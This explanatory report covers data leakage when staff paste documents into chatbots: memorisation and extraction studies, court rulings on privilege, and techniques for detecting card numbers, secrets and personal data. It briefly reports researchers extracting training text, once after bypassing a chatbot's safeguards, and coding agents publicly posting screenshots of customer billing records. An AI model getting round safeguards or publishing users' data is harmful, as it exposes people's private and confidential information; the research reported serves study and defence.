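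An organisation is more likely to face a demand for chats in its own disputes. An opponent in a lawsuit can ask for relevant chats just as it asks for emails, and the organisation has to search for them, which is hard when they are in personal accounts.

### Whether a model would repeat a pasted page

In 2023, many employers feared that a chatbot would learn a secret from one company's employee and repeat it to a rival. In a warning to Amazon staff that January, a lawyer reportedly said that ChatGPT's answers had closely resembled internal material. Employees' prompts were very unlikely to be the cause, because ChatGPT had been public for less than two months and most of its model's training text dated from 2021 or earlier. A more likely explanation is that similar material was already on the web.

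Models can reproduce text from their training data, which is called memorisation. When a model trains on a passage, its parameters shift slightly so that it gives a higher probability to each token that came next. If the passage recurs many times, the shifts add up until the model can continue it word for word. A passage that occurs once causes one small shift, which training on later text can partly undo.

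*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reports the first large test of whether training data could be extracted from a released model. The team had GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, generate 600,000 pieces of text, and used statistical scores to pick 1,800 that looked memorised. They checked these against the training data and found that 604 contained passages from it. Of those 604, 32 included contact details such as phone numbers and addresses.

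Some of the recovered strings came from a single document, but the ones the team listed as examples each appeared at least ten times in that document.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an unusual request that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce raw text, some of it from its training data. For about $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, which they confirmed by comparing the output with about nine terabytes of public web text. Private chats would not be in that collection, so the experiment could not show whether any of the output came from users' prompts.

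More recent work has concentrated on books. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, though the models they tested hadn't memorised most books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered about 96% of the same novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to, and 4% from GPT-4.1. Safeguards on a commercial chatbot therefore don't remove what the model has memorised. Harry Potter, however, is widely copied and quoted on the web.

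Repeating a passage in the training data disproportionately increases how often a model reproduces it. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models produced a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Developers now routinely remove duplicates, partly for this reason.

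Models also lack the capacity to store most of their training text. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated from experiments on small models that they can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, it can store about 250 billion bits. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.017 bits per token. Storing a token of English exactly takes perhaps two bits, even when the model uses its general knowledge of the language to predict it. The model could therefore store at most about 1% of its training text word for word, and repeated passages are the most likely to be stored.

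For the analyst's draft to reach a competitor this way, a whole series of things would have to happen:

- The analyst used an account that allows training, and the provider selected that chat from an enormous number of others.
- The text got through the provider's filters. OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information in training data, though a revenue figure isn't personal.
- The model memorised a passage that it had seen once.
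- The competitor asked in a way that drew the passage out, and could tell it from the plausible figures that a chatbot may invent.

No published experiment has recovered a page that one person pasted once into a commercial chatbot, but such recovery can't be ruled out, because larger models memorise more and outsiders can't inspect what providers train on. The risk is higher for text that many employees paste, such as a key in a configuration file that developers paste whenever they ask for help with the file.

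Breach is the larger risk for most documents, because it needs only one stored copy and one mistake. The risks also depend on how long a document stays sensitive. The draft earnings release is sensitive for nine days, while a new model takes months to train and release, so memorisation would come too late to help a trader. A lawsuit would almost always come too late as well, but a thief reading the provider's logs that week could trade on the release. A chemical formula or a patient's history stays sensitive for decades, so it is exposed to all three risks, and the five-year copies in a training archive matter much more than they do for the earnings release.

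### Legal harm without a leak

A document can lose legal protection even if nobody at the provider reads it. The defendant in *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, was a finance executive facing fraud charges in New York. Heppner had used Claude to prepare documents about the case and then shared them with defence lawyers. Federal agents found the documents when they seized Heppner's devices, and prosecutors wanted to use them.

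Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the research. Rakoff also held that the exchanges were not confidential. According to National Law Review's *The AI Knows Too Much* (2026), an article by lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, he noted that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share users' data with certain third parties, and concluded that users lack substantial privacy interests in what they tell public AI platforms.

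The first two grounds are hard to fault. A client who wrote the same notes after reading a law book could not make them privileged by later giving them to a lawyer. The confidentiality ground is weaker, because email providers also reserve the right to disclose messages when the law requires it, and courts don't usually treat a client's email to a lawyer as public for that reason. If such a privacy policy were enough to destroy confidentiality, much ordinary legal correspondence would lose its protection. The ruling also offers little guidance on business accounts, whose contracts typically require the provider to keep the customer's data confidential.

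That same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refusing to make a plaintiff who had no lawyer hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. The judge relied on work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit. A litigant generally loses this protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to get it to one, and the judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person. Privilege is easier to lose, because disclosure to almost any outsider can be enough. The two decisions can therefore both be right, and neither binds other courts.

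The Sheppard Mullin lawyers expect litigants to extend *Heppner* to trade secrets. An opponent could argue that a company whose staff pasted information into a public chatbot had voluntarily disclosed it to an outsider, and so had not taken the reasonable steps the law requires to keep it secret. They add that the employee's intentions hardly matter, and that an engineer who pastes code to find a bug creates the same legal problem as one who steals it.

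That comparison partly undercuts the article's argument. Trade-secret law protects companies from employees who take secrets, and a theft doesn't end the protection if the company had guarded the information properly. By the same logic, one engineer's breach of a well-enforced rule should not end it either. A company is at greater risk of losing protection if it knew that staff were pasting code into personal accounts and did nothing, or if it approved a tool whose terms let the provider train on the code. The argument is still a prediction about what courts will do, and the article cites no case in which a company lost a trade secret because of a pasted prompt.

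The practical advice applies either way. The lawyers think courts are most likely to credit technical controls, including DLP software that blocks uploads to unapproved platforms, restrictions on consumer AI sites and logs of AI use. A court looks at the measures in place when the misappropriation happened, so a policy written afterwards doesn't count. The lawyers also warn American employers against a blanket ban on AI or a sweeping confidentiality rule, because either can be challenged under labour law if it discourages staff from discussing pay and working conditions.

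## Detecting card numbers, credentials and known documents

Before DLP software can block a pasted document, it has to recognise sensitive content in it. The checks that need the least computation compare characters and ignore what the text means. They work well for items with a fixed format, such as card numbers, and for text the organisation already has a copy of, such as a customer list or a contract.

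### Card numbers and the Luhn check

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. A simple one for Visa cards matches a 4 followed by 15 more digits, with optional spaces or hyphens between groups of four. The software lists every match in a prompt. Some order numbers and parcel-tracking codes also match, so the software then tests each match with arithmetic.

The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the other digits so that computers can catch typing errors. The test that uses it is the Luhn check, after Hans Peter Luhn of IBM. It works as follows on 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that payment companies publish for testing:

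1. Starting from the right, leave the first digit alone, double the second, leave the third alone, and so on. This doubles the 4 and seven of the 1s, giving an 8 and seven 2s.
2. If doubling gives a number above 9, subtract 9. That doesn't happen here.
3. Add everything up. The doubled digits come to 22 and the eight untouched 1s to 8, a total of 30.
4. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10, as 30 is.

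For any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the Luhn total divisible by 10, so about one random 16-digit number in ten passes the check. A shop whose order numbers have 16 digits and start with 4 would see about a tenth of them flagged as Visa cards. A rule can reduce these false alarms by also requiring a word such as "card" or "expiry" nearby, but it will then miss a bare list of card numbers.

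Checksums filter out more false matches for some identifiers than for others. Only about one in 97 random candidates passes the check on international bank account numbers. US Social Security numbers have no check digit, so almost any nine digits in the right grouping look valid. This may partly explain why they came second in Zscaler's ranking of violations.

In *SafeGPT*, Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much regular expressions contribute to a larger detection system. On 60 synthetic prompts containing sensitive data, regular expressions alone caught 40. The full system, which adds named-entity recognition and other steps, caught 42, but only nine without the regular expressions. Most of the sensitive items were explicit identifiers, which favours regular expressions. On a more varied set of business prompts, they found 15 of 22 sensitive prompts and flagged 14 of 28 harmless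 ones.

### Keys and passwords

Many services issue keys with a recognisable prefix. Amazon's cloud key IDs often start with AKIA and GitHub's personal tokens with ghp_, so a rule can look for the prefix followed by the right number of characters. Such rules raise few false alarms, but they find only the kinds of key that somebody has written a rule for.

To find the rest, including passwords, scanners look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, the average unpredictability of a string's characters, in bits per character:

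H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string that consists of character i. *Rare Not Random*, an essay by the creator of the scanner Gitleaks, compares two 12-character strings. In aaaaaa111111, two characters each make up half the string, so H is 1. In xA9fP2qL0sRw, all 12 characters differ, so each has a share of 1/12 and H is log₂ 12, or about 3.58. Gitleaks uses a cutoff of 3.5 for generic secrets, so it would keep the second string and discard the first.

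The cutoff misses every password of 11 characters or fewer, however random, because a string of n characters can't score more than log₂ n, and log₂ 11 is about 3.46, which is below 3.5. It can also flag file hashes and the long identifiers that databases assign to records, which look random but give access to nothing.

The essay proposes a different measure, a string's length divided by the number of tokens it splits into. Common words become single tokens and random strings break into many, so random-looking secrets score low. The password mcjrx4 has an entropy of 2.58, too low for the usual cutoff to catch, but its six characters split into four tokens, and its score of 1.5 is well under the essay's limit of 2.5. The measure misses password123, which is mostly an ordinary word.

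The essay tested both measures on CredData, a collection of labelled credentials maintained by engineers at Samsung. Entropy kept 70.4% of the real secrets and the token measure kept 98.6% when they were used to filter strings already picked out as candidates. In a complete scanner the gain was smaller, with recall rising from 69% to 87%.

### Testing whether a key works

A scanner can also test a key by sending a harmless request to the service that issued it. If the service accepts the request, the key is live, not expired or an example from documentation. Security products use the result to rank alerts. Palo Alto Networks, for instance, gives priority to valid and privileged credentials and never raises the urgency of an alert based only on entropy.

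Live testing works only for services the scanner's maker has built a test for. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that 46% of critical secrets have no such test. An untested password for an internal database may be more dangerous than a working key to a weather service, so a company that acts only on confirmed keys will ignore some of its worst leaks.

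### How many secrets leak

In 2025, GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved batches of code changes) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. That was 34% more than in 2024, but commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. The number of AI service keys it found rose 81% to about 1.28 million, though some of that rise may be because GitGuardian added many detection rules for AI services during the year.

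Many leaked credentials keep working for years. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million public repositories (project folders) from a snapshot assembled for training AI models. In July 2026 the company, which makes the scanner TruffleHog, tested every credential it found, and 543,699 still worked. Half had been public for more than two years.

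GitHub blocks uploads that contain secrets it recognises, and Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which those kinds leak. But 51.8% of the working credentials were of kinds that GitHub doesn't block by default. It is hard to cover every kind. For example, a Google Maps key, which developers are meant to put in public web pages, has the same prefix as a Gemini key, which a stranger could use to run up a bill. Pattern matching can't distinguish the two, and GitHub doesn't block either.

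Secrets are easiest to count in public code, but an office assistant searches private files. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of its customers' internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. About 28% of incidents were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, where colleagues paste passwords to fix urgent problems.

Code written with AI tools also leaks secrets. In 2025, 3.2% of public commits co-written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The gap had nearly closed by December. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as other commits, so its leak rate per line of code may never have been much higher than theirs.

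The tools also create new places for secrets to end up. Claude Code lets a developer permanently approve a command with "don't ask again". Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security company Apiiro found database passwords and other credentials in approvals that developers had unknowingly published. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes keys leaking through the plain-language instructions that people save for agents, and through program output that the model reads. According to the study, existing detectors don't cover either case because they search for secrets as quoted values in code.

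### How accurate secret scanners are

Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, shows that a single character can determine whether a scanner detects a key. Mishra generated keys from the scanners' own patterns and put them in 12 places where keys occur, such as a settings file or a web address. Gitleaks found keys in quotation marks but missed six of the nine types it covers when a comma or closing bracket followed the key, because its rules for those types accepted only certain characters after a key, including a quotation mark, a space or a semicolon. An ordinary message to a chatbot could include a comma after a key.

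Mishra's own scanner had a different fault. For five kinds of key, it missed some or all of those ending in a hyphen. About one in 64 keys for SendGrid, an email service, ends in a hyphen, and the scanner missed all of these. Mishra's first repair fixed this but made the scanner miss other keys it had previously found.

TruffleHog reported Amazon key IDs only when the matching secret key was in the same file. This is sensible because a thief can't use the ID without the secret, but it lowers the scanner's score in tests that use one credential at a time.

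Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested scanners on the code that web applications send to visitors' browsers. At one organisation, 113 of about 2,000 such applications exposed live credentials. Gorijala used Claude and manual review to list 194 credentials from these, then ran nine scanners. All nine missed the same 27 credentials. Some of the others were encrypted, with the decryption key in the same code, so only a tool that examined the running application could find them. Gorijala developed one of the tools and discloses this as a conflict of interest.

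The table sets these results beside those of an older comparison, *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023).

| Study | What the scanners searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A Comparative Study* | Real leaked credentials | Gitleaks: recall 88%, precision 46%. TruffleHog: recall 52% |
| Mishra | Generated keys of ten types | Gitleaks: recall 80% or 90%, depending on how the keys were generated. TruffleHog: recall 60% |
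| *Rare Not Random* | CredData | Rules with entropy: recall 69%, precision 89%. Rules with the token measure added: recall 87%, precision 91% |
| Gorijala | Code sent to browsers | Best scanner of static code: recall 37%. Best scanner of running applications: recall 78% |

These figures don't support a ranking of the scanners. In Mishra's test, each scanner found either every key of a given type or none, so the 400 keys amounted to ten observations. No difference between the tools was statistically significant. The material a scanner searches seems to matter at least as much as the choice of scanner. None of these tests used chatbot prompts or reported results separately for AI-written code, so a company that wants to screen prompts has to test a scanner on its own prompts.

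Scanner makers now also use language models to judge doubtful matches. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reports that a model that looked at how the code used each string removed 75.76% of a sample of false alarms confirmed by customers. GitHub gives no figure for real secrets that the model dismissed by mistake.

### Matching customer records

A customer's account number may have no check digit or distinctive prefix, but the bank can find it by exact matching because it has a list of all its account numbers. Software prepares the list in advance. It puts each value into a standard form, for instance by removing spaces and converting capitals to lowercase, and then hashes it, which means converting it into a short code that is always the same for the same input. The DLP system stores the hashes instead of the customers' details.

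When an employee sends a prompt, the system picks out strings that could be account numbers, hashes them in the same way and looks them up. If the bank has two million customers and uses eight-digit account numbers, one in 50 of the 100 million possible numbers belongs to a customer, so an eight-digit invoice number has a 2% chance of matching by accident. The bank can avoid most of these false matches by raising an alarm only if the surname from the same record also appears nearby.

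Exact matching is precise, but changing a single character changes the whole hash, so "Jansen" doesn't match "Janssen", and a phone number with a country code doesn't match the same number without one. It also misses customers who joined after the list was last updated.

The hashes also need protecting. Anyone who knows how the system makes them can hash all 100 million possible account numbers on an ordinary computer and see which ones are on the list. The usual defence is to mix a secret value into every hash and store that value separately.

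### Fingerprints of known documents

A contract or a draft earnings release has no fixed format, but the organisation can register a copy to compare other documents against. A hash of the whole file matches only exact copies, because changing one comma produces a different hash. Fingerprinting hashes many small pieces of the document instead, so it can match edited copies too.

Suppose the registered document reads, "Revenue fell 8 per cent to $412 million. The board will cut the dividend." Removing punctuation and capitals leaves 14 words, which form 12 overlapping three-word sequences, starting with "revenue fell 8", "fell 8 per" and "8 per cent". The software stores a hash of each sequence. It then splits and hashes every prompt in the same way and counts the hashes it shares with the document.

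| Text in the prompt | Sequences shared |
|---|---|
| Both sentences, unchanged | 12 of 12 |
| Both sentences, with "will" changed to "may" | 9 of 12 |
| The first sentence only | 6 of 12 |
| "Sales were $412 million, down 8%, and directors will pay a smaller dividend." | 0 of 12 |

The last row accurately paraphrases the document, keeping both figures and the news about the dividend, but shares no three consecutive words with it, so its score is zero. A fingerprint could therefore detect the analyst's draft when it is sent to a chatbot but miss the summary the chatbot returns.

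Choosing a different sequence length doesn't solve the problem. Two-word sequences would match on "412 million" but would also match many unrelated documents. Longer sequences cause fewer accidental matches but are easier to break, because one edited word alters every sequence that contains it.

The software also has to measure overlap as a share of the right text. If someone pastes a 100-word paragraph from a 20,000-word contract, the prompt contains only about 0.5% of the contract's sequences, but all of the pasted sequences match the contract. A rule based on the share of the document would miss the paste, while a rule based on the share of the pasted text would flag it. The second rule would also flag a standard clause that appears in every contract the company signs, unless someone excludes such clauses first.

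Fingerprinting also depends on somebody registering the document. If the finance department registers Monday's draft, the fingerprint will still match most of a lightly edited version on Tuesday, but it won't match notes that an analyst typed straight into the chatbot.

### Text the checks can't read properly

All of these checks need text, so a scanner that cannot read images would miss sensitive information in a screenshot. Markovic describes a leak of screenshots in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026). Developers at more than 300 organisations had asked coding agents to prove that interface changes worked, and some of the agents posted screenshots publicly so that reviewers could see them. The images included customers' billing records and a financial firm's withdrawal screen for a named client.

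Software can extract the text from an image or a scanned page, but it makes mistakes. If it misreads one digit of a card number, the Luhn check always fails, because the check is designed to catch any single wrong digit. The DLP system then discards a real card number as a false alarm, although a person looking at the page could read it easily.

Spreadsheets can cause a similar miss. Excel keeps only 15 significant digits, so if someone enters a 16-digit card number as an ordinary number, the last digit becomes zero. The test number above would become 4111 1111 1111 1110, which fails the Luhn check with a total of 29. The customer is still exposed, because anyone who knows the Luhn check can work out the missing digit. These gaps matter because, in Harmonic Security's data, most exposures of card numbers to AI tools came from files.

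Software has to unpack an archive such as a ZIP file before it can search the contents, and it can't unpack a password-protected file without the password. If a system inspects each message in a conversation separately, a rule that requires both a customer's surname and account number won't match when an employee types them in different messages. Someone who deliberately disguises text can defeat any of these checks.

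Language affects some checks more than others. The Luhn check works in any language, but a rule that also needs the English word "expiry" will miss a card number on a Dutch order form. Patterns that look only for the digits 0 to 9 miss numbers written in the numerals common in much of the Arab world. Chinese and Japanese don't normally put spaces between words, so fingerprinting software that relies on spaces can't form word sequences from them. Translating a document defeats fingerprinting in the same way as paraphrasing it, and people often ask chatbots to translate.

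## Detecting names and confidential content in prose

Patterns and fingerprints can't find a colleague's name in a pasted email unless the name is on a list, and they miss a confidential plan that an employee describes in new words. Detecting either requires software that takes account of the surrounding text, ranging from small models that mark names to large language models that follow written instructions. Published test results for this software vary widely. Microsoft's Presidio caught 100% of the personal data in one test and 13% in another.

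### How software marks names

Named-entity recognition (NER) is a trained model's marking of names, places, organisations and similar items in text. The model gives every word, or piece of a word, a label. For the sentence "Ask May Brook about the Reading invoice", a good model would produce these labels:

| Ask | May | Brook | about | the | Reading | invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B-PER | I-PER | O | O | B-LOC | O |

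B marks the first word of an item, I marks each later word in it, and O marks every word outside an item. PER stands for person and LOC for location. Software uses these labels to join "May" and "Brook" into one name. If two names stand side by side, the second B shows where the second name begins.

The model learns to find names from text that people have labelled by hand, using clues such as capital letters and neighbouring words. For example, a capitalised word after "Ask" is usually a person's name. These clues let the model mark names that are on no list and never appeared in its training text. Matching words against a list of first names and towns would work badly, because "May" can also be a month and "Reading" can also be an activity.

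Clues can also mislead. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Redacting Personal Data* that spaCy, a widely used open-source language library, mistook "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person and sometimes merged a name at the top of a page with the address on the next line.

Many NER models have only a few labels. CoNLL-2003, a standard training dataset, is news text marked for people, organisations, places and miscellaneous names. A model trained on it has no label for a date of birth or a password. It also gives Shakespeare and a hospital patient the same label, so a person or another program still has to decide which names are private.

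### How Presidio combines names and patterns

Presidio is an open-source toolkit for finding and masking personal data. It combines NER with the pattern methods that find card and phone numbers:

1. A language model, usually one of spaCy's, marks people and places.
2. Patterns pick out items such as email addresses and card numbers, and checksums discard strings that can't be valid.
3. Presidio gives each find a type and a confidence score. A nearby word such as "phone" can raise the score of a string of digits.
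4. It drops finds that score below a threshold set by the user, and a separate component replaces the rest with placeholders.

Yashwant and colleagues at the staffing company ManpowerGroup compared Presidio with three simpler designs. The first used only regular expressions, the second used Presidio for names and regular expressions for everything else, and the third replaced Presidio with spaCy's name-marking component alone. All four also removed the name of the person the document was about, which a company usually has in its own systems.

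The test used 100 invented résumés for warehouse jobs, averaging 523 characters. Each contained nine pieces of personal data to remove and six business terms to keep, such as an employer or a skill. Regular expressions caught 800 of the 900 pieces of personal data, or 88.9%. The other three designs caught all 900, and no design removed a business term.

All 100 misses were referees' names, one per résumé, which the system didn't know in advance and which followed no pattern. The 88.9% detection rate therefore depends on how many referees a résumé lists. If each résumé had listed three referees instead of one, with a phone number for each, the same regular expressions would have caught 10 of 13 pieces of information, or 77%.

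The 100% result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the generator chose referees from only five names. NER's whole advantage came from recognising those names in the same position on the page. The team had also written a list of exceptions for words that spaCy mistook for people, and without it the three designs that use NER would have masked "pallet jack". Yashwant and colleagues expect all four designs to miss some items in real text.

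### Small models trained to redact

A developer can also train a model specifically to find personal data. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, so the text doesn't have to leave the machine. It is designed to detect eight categories: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords (OpenAI, 2026).

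Privacy Filter's developers converted a language model that predicts the next token into one that labels tokens. A model that writes text can use only the words before the current one, but Privacy Filter also uses the words after it. Each of its eight layers draws on up to 128 tokens on either side.

For each token, the software calculates the probability of 33 labels. One label means "nothing to mask", and the other 32 combine each of the eight categories with a marker showing whether the token begins an item, falls inside it, ends it, or is the whole item. The software then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, which rules out an "inside" label with no beginning before it. Users can adjust this last step to mask more text or less.

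On PII-Masking-300k, a public collection of synthetic text, Privacy Filter had a recall of 98% and a precision of 94%. It performed worse when there were fewer clues. In OpenAI's own tests, the model found 92% of phone numbers that came after an explanation such as "This is my home landline number", 57% of those that came before the explanation, and 32% of those with no explanation. If an employee pastes a bare column of phone numbers into a chatbot, the model has little context for identifying them.

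Recall also varied by language. On sentences with the explanation first, it was 96% in English and about 72% in Turkish, Indonesian and Arabic. When writers spelled out digits as words, recall was 67%.

OpenAI illustrates the model with an email confirming the date of a product launch. The output masks the names, contact details, a project file number and the launch date, but still shows that a launch is coming and that the email concerns second-quarter planning. Masking the launch date was an error under OpenAI's definition of a private date, which covers only dates that identify a private person. The error would help a company that wanted to keep the launch secret, but would remove the most important fact in the email for one that wanted a chatbot to draft a reply.

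Privacy Filter can also do badly when an organisation defines personal data differently. SPY, a dataset of invented legal and medical questions, marks only the details of the person asking. Privacy Filter also masked the details of other people mentioned, and its precision was 41%. Further training on a tenth of SPY's training examples raised precision to 96%. An organisation with unusual rules can therefore improve the model a lot, but somebody has to label the examples first.

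*A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) shows that models trained to mask personal data can be less accurate on real conversation than on test data. Acharya and Shrestha trained two open models, T5-small and the larger Mistral 7B, to rewrite text with the personal data masked. On test examples from the same collection as the training data, accuracy was about 97% for T5 and 98.5% for Mistral. When they connected both models to a bot on the chat service Discord, where a small group of people typed real messages, accuracy fell to 79% for T5 and 88% for Mistral.

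Those percentages overstate how well a model detects sensitive words, because accuracy also counts the harmless words it correctly leaves alone, and most words are harmless. The fall in accuracy is still informative, because chatbot prompts are often closer to the slang and broken sentences people type to one another than to the more formal training text.

Models that rewrite text can also add words that weren't in the original. One of Acharya and Shrestha's training runs produced a version of Mistral that repeated itself and invented text, making its output 42% longer than it should have been. Labelling models such as Privacy Filter only mark the existing words, so they can mask the wrong ones but can't add any.

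### Asking a large model

A large language model needs no special training to detect names and confidential content. The user gives it an instruction and the text to screen, and asks for an answer in a format that other software can process.

In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) gave each large model a whole document and told it to prepare the document for public release by removing listed types of information, including names, account numbers and medical or financial details. The model had to pick the narrowest piece of text each time and return its choices in the form of file edits, which they found worked better than asking an ordinary question. Their software then turned the edits into redactions, which requires the model to have copied each piece of text exactly.

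An organisation can ask about a whole passage in the same way, for example, "Does this text describe a dismissal, a lawsuit or a product that the company has not announced? Answer yes or no, and quote the sentence." It can cover another subject by adding a few words to the question, whereas Privacy Filter recognises only its eight categories until somebody trains it further.

This check sends the text to a model, so if an outside provider runs the model, the text leaves the organisation before the check is complete. The method therefore makes sense only if the organisation runs the model itself or already trusts the provider with that text.

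Large models can also take over just the parts of the job that patterns do badly. Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, built a system called RECAP for 13 combinations of language and country, from Hindi in India to Dutch in Belgium. It works in three stages:

1. Regular expressions written for each country find items with a fixed format, while OpenAI's GPT-4o looks for names, addresses, usernames and passwords.
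2. If several patterns match the same string, for example because a tax number and a phone number have the same length, GPT-4o receives the text and picks the most suitable label.
3. A fixed rule removes finds that lie inside a longer one, such as an "age" of 24 inside "24 Lincoln Avenue". GPT-4o then looks at the sentences around the remaining ages and card security codes and rejects those that make no sense there.

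RECAP was tested on text that experts had written and filled with invented personal data. Its recall across all 13 versions was 60.5%, compared with 43.7% for GPT-4o alone and 36.2% for ordinary NER models.

The comparison with GPT-4o is fairer than the one with the NER models, because RECAP and GPT-4o had to find the same items. GPT-4o alone had slightly better precision (80% against 73%), so the patterns helped mainly by finding items the model had overlooked. In Swedish, the study scored the NER model on 253 items and RECAP on 1,615, because NER models have labels for only a few of the more than 300 types that RECAP covers. Rajgarhia and colleagues warn that the comparison with NER models is not one-to-one.

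Although RECAP had the better average, the Vietnamese NER model, built for that language, found 82% of the items in its smaller test, while RECAP found 45% in the larger one. An organisation that mainly needs to find names in Vietnamese might do better with the NER model. Overall, RECAP still missed about four items in ten, though it used GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced.

### Why one test finds 100% and another under 14%

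*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) aims to test detectors on as many kinds of text as possible. It merges ten public datasets, including Wikipedia sentences, news, synthetic personal records and American company filings, and maps their labels to 48 types. It tests eight systems on a sample of 1,398 records containing 3,383 labelled items.

Jha ranked the systems by F1, a single figure that combines precision and recall:

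F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Presidio came first with an F1 of 0.1385, from a precision of 15.2% and a recall of 12.7%. A specialist model for financial filings had a precision of 70% but found only 2% of the items, so its F1 was 0.04.

Presidio also took part in the résumé test, so the two studies can be compared directly.

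| | Yashwant and colleagues | Jha |
|---|---|---|
| **Texts** | 100 invented résumés with one layout | 1,398 records from ten datasets |
| **Items to find** | 900, of nine kinds | 3,383, of up to 48 types |
| **City names** | Had to stay in the text | Counted as items to find |
| **When a find counts** | The value no longer appears in the output | Position and type both match the label exactly |
| **Presidio's recall** | 100% | 12.7% |

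The gap is partly due to the texts tested. Yashwant and colleagues had adapted Presidio to their résumés, while Jha used its default settings on texts ranging from Reuters news to bank documents.

Another part comes from label types that most of the systems don't cover. The largest group in Jha's sample is 873 financial tags, which are figures in company filings that accountants have labelled as revenue, assets and so on. Those filings are public, so the figures are neither personal nor secret. Only the financial specialist had labels for them, so every other system scored zero.

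The low scores must come mostly from causes other than these tags. Presidio found about 430 of the 3,383 items. Without the 873 financial tags, its recall would rise only to 17% and its F1 to about 0.16, if the number of false alarms stayed the same.

Exact scoring probably makes software look much worse at masking names than it is. Suppose a text mentions "Dr Ana Ruiz", the label covers "Ana Ruiz" and the software masks all three words. The name is hidden, but exact scoring counts one missed item and one false alarm. Under the relaxed scoring that Acharya and Shrestha describe, any overlap with the label counts as correct if the type is right.

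The scoring method can substantially change a model's F1. In OpenAI's tests on CredData, the collection of credentials in code, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.84 when OpenAI scored each token separately and 0.62 when it required exact boundaries, although the model's output was the same.

The type has to match as well, and Jha's types overlap. PIIBench has separate types for "person" and "name", and for "organisation" and "company", because the ten datasets used different words. A detector that finds a name can therefore get no credit because it chose the wrong one of two near-synonyms. Other types are oddly broad. The "person" type includes gender, height and eye colour, and the "credit card" type includes the name of the card's issuer, so a detector that looks only for card numbers will miss some items.

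The email results suggest that something other than the detector's ability lowered the scores. Email addresses are among the easiest items to find, and the regular expressions in the résumé test caught all 100. Yet Presidio, which also uses a pattern for them, had an F1 of 0.13 on PIIBench's email addresses. It also found none of the 23 credit-card items. Invented card numbers often fail the Luhn check, and Presidio would have been right to discard any that did, but Jha doesn't explain why Presidio missed them.

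Neither study shows how well Presidio would perform on a company's own prompts. The résumé test was too easy, and much of PIIBench measures agreement with one set of labels. The résumé team's scoring method is worth copying with a few hundred of an organisation's own prompts. The team counted how many sensitive values somebody could still read after redaction, and how many useful terms had disappeared.

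Labeling errors also affect these tests. When OpenAI reviewed PII-Masking-300k, it found about 10,000 items that Privacy Filter had marked and that the dataset's makers had apparently forgotten to label. Acharya and Shrestha found 1,150 pieces of personal data, mostly email addresses and phone numbers, left unmasked in the supposedly correct answers of a related dataset. Such errors can cause a model's correct detections to be scored as mistakes, and a model trained on those answers learns to leave some personal data unmasked.

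### When the same sentence is harmless or confidential

All these methods start from the words of the text, but the words alone are often not enough to tell whether something is confidential. The sentence "We are closing the Rotterdam office in March" is harmless on the company's website but confidential in a memo to two directors, written before the staff in Rotterdam know. An NER model would mark "Rotterdam" and "March" in both places, but neither word is what makes the memo confidential.

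The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information and the terms on which the sender shared it. A patient's phone number may properly go from the patient to a clinic and on to a specialist, but not from the clinic to an advertiser.

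A detector that receives only a pasted sentence can identify only the kind of information it contains and perhaps whom it concerns. Brynjólfsson and colleagues give the example of a quarterly financial report that seems harmless until the words "DO NOT DISTRIBUTE" appear at the top. If an employee copies one paragraph from the middle of that report, the detector doesn't receive the warning.

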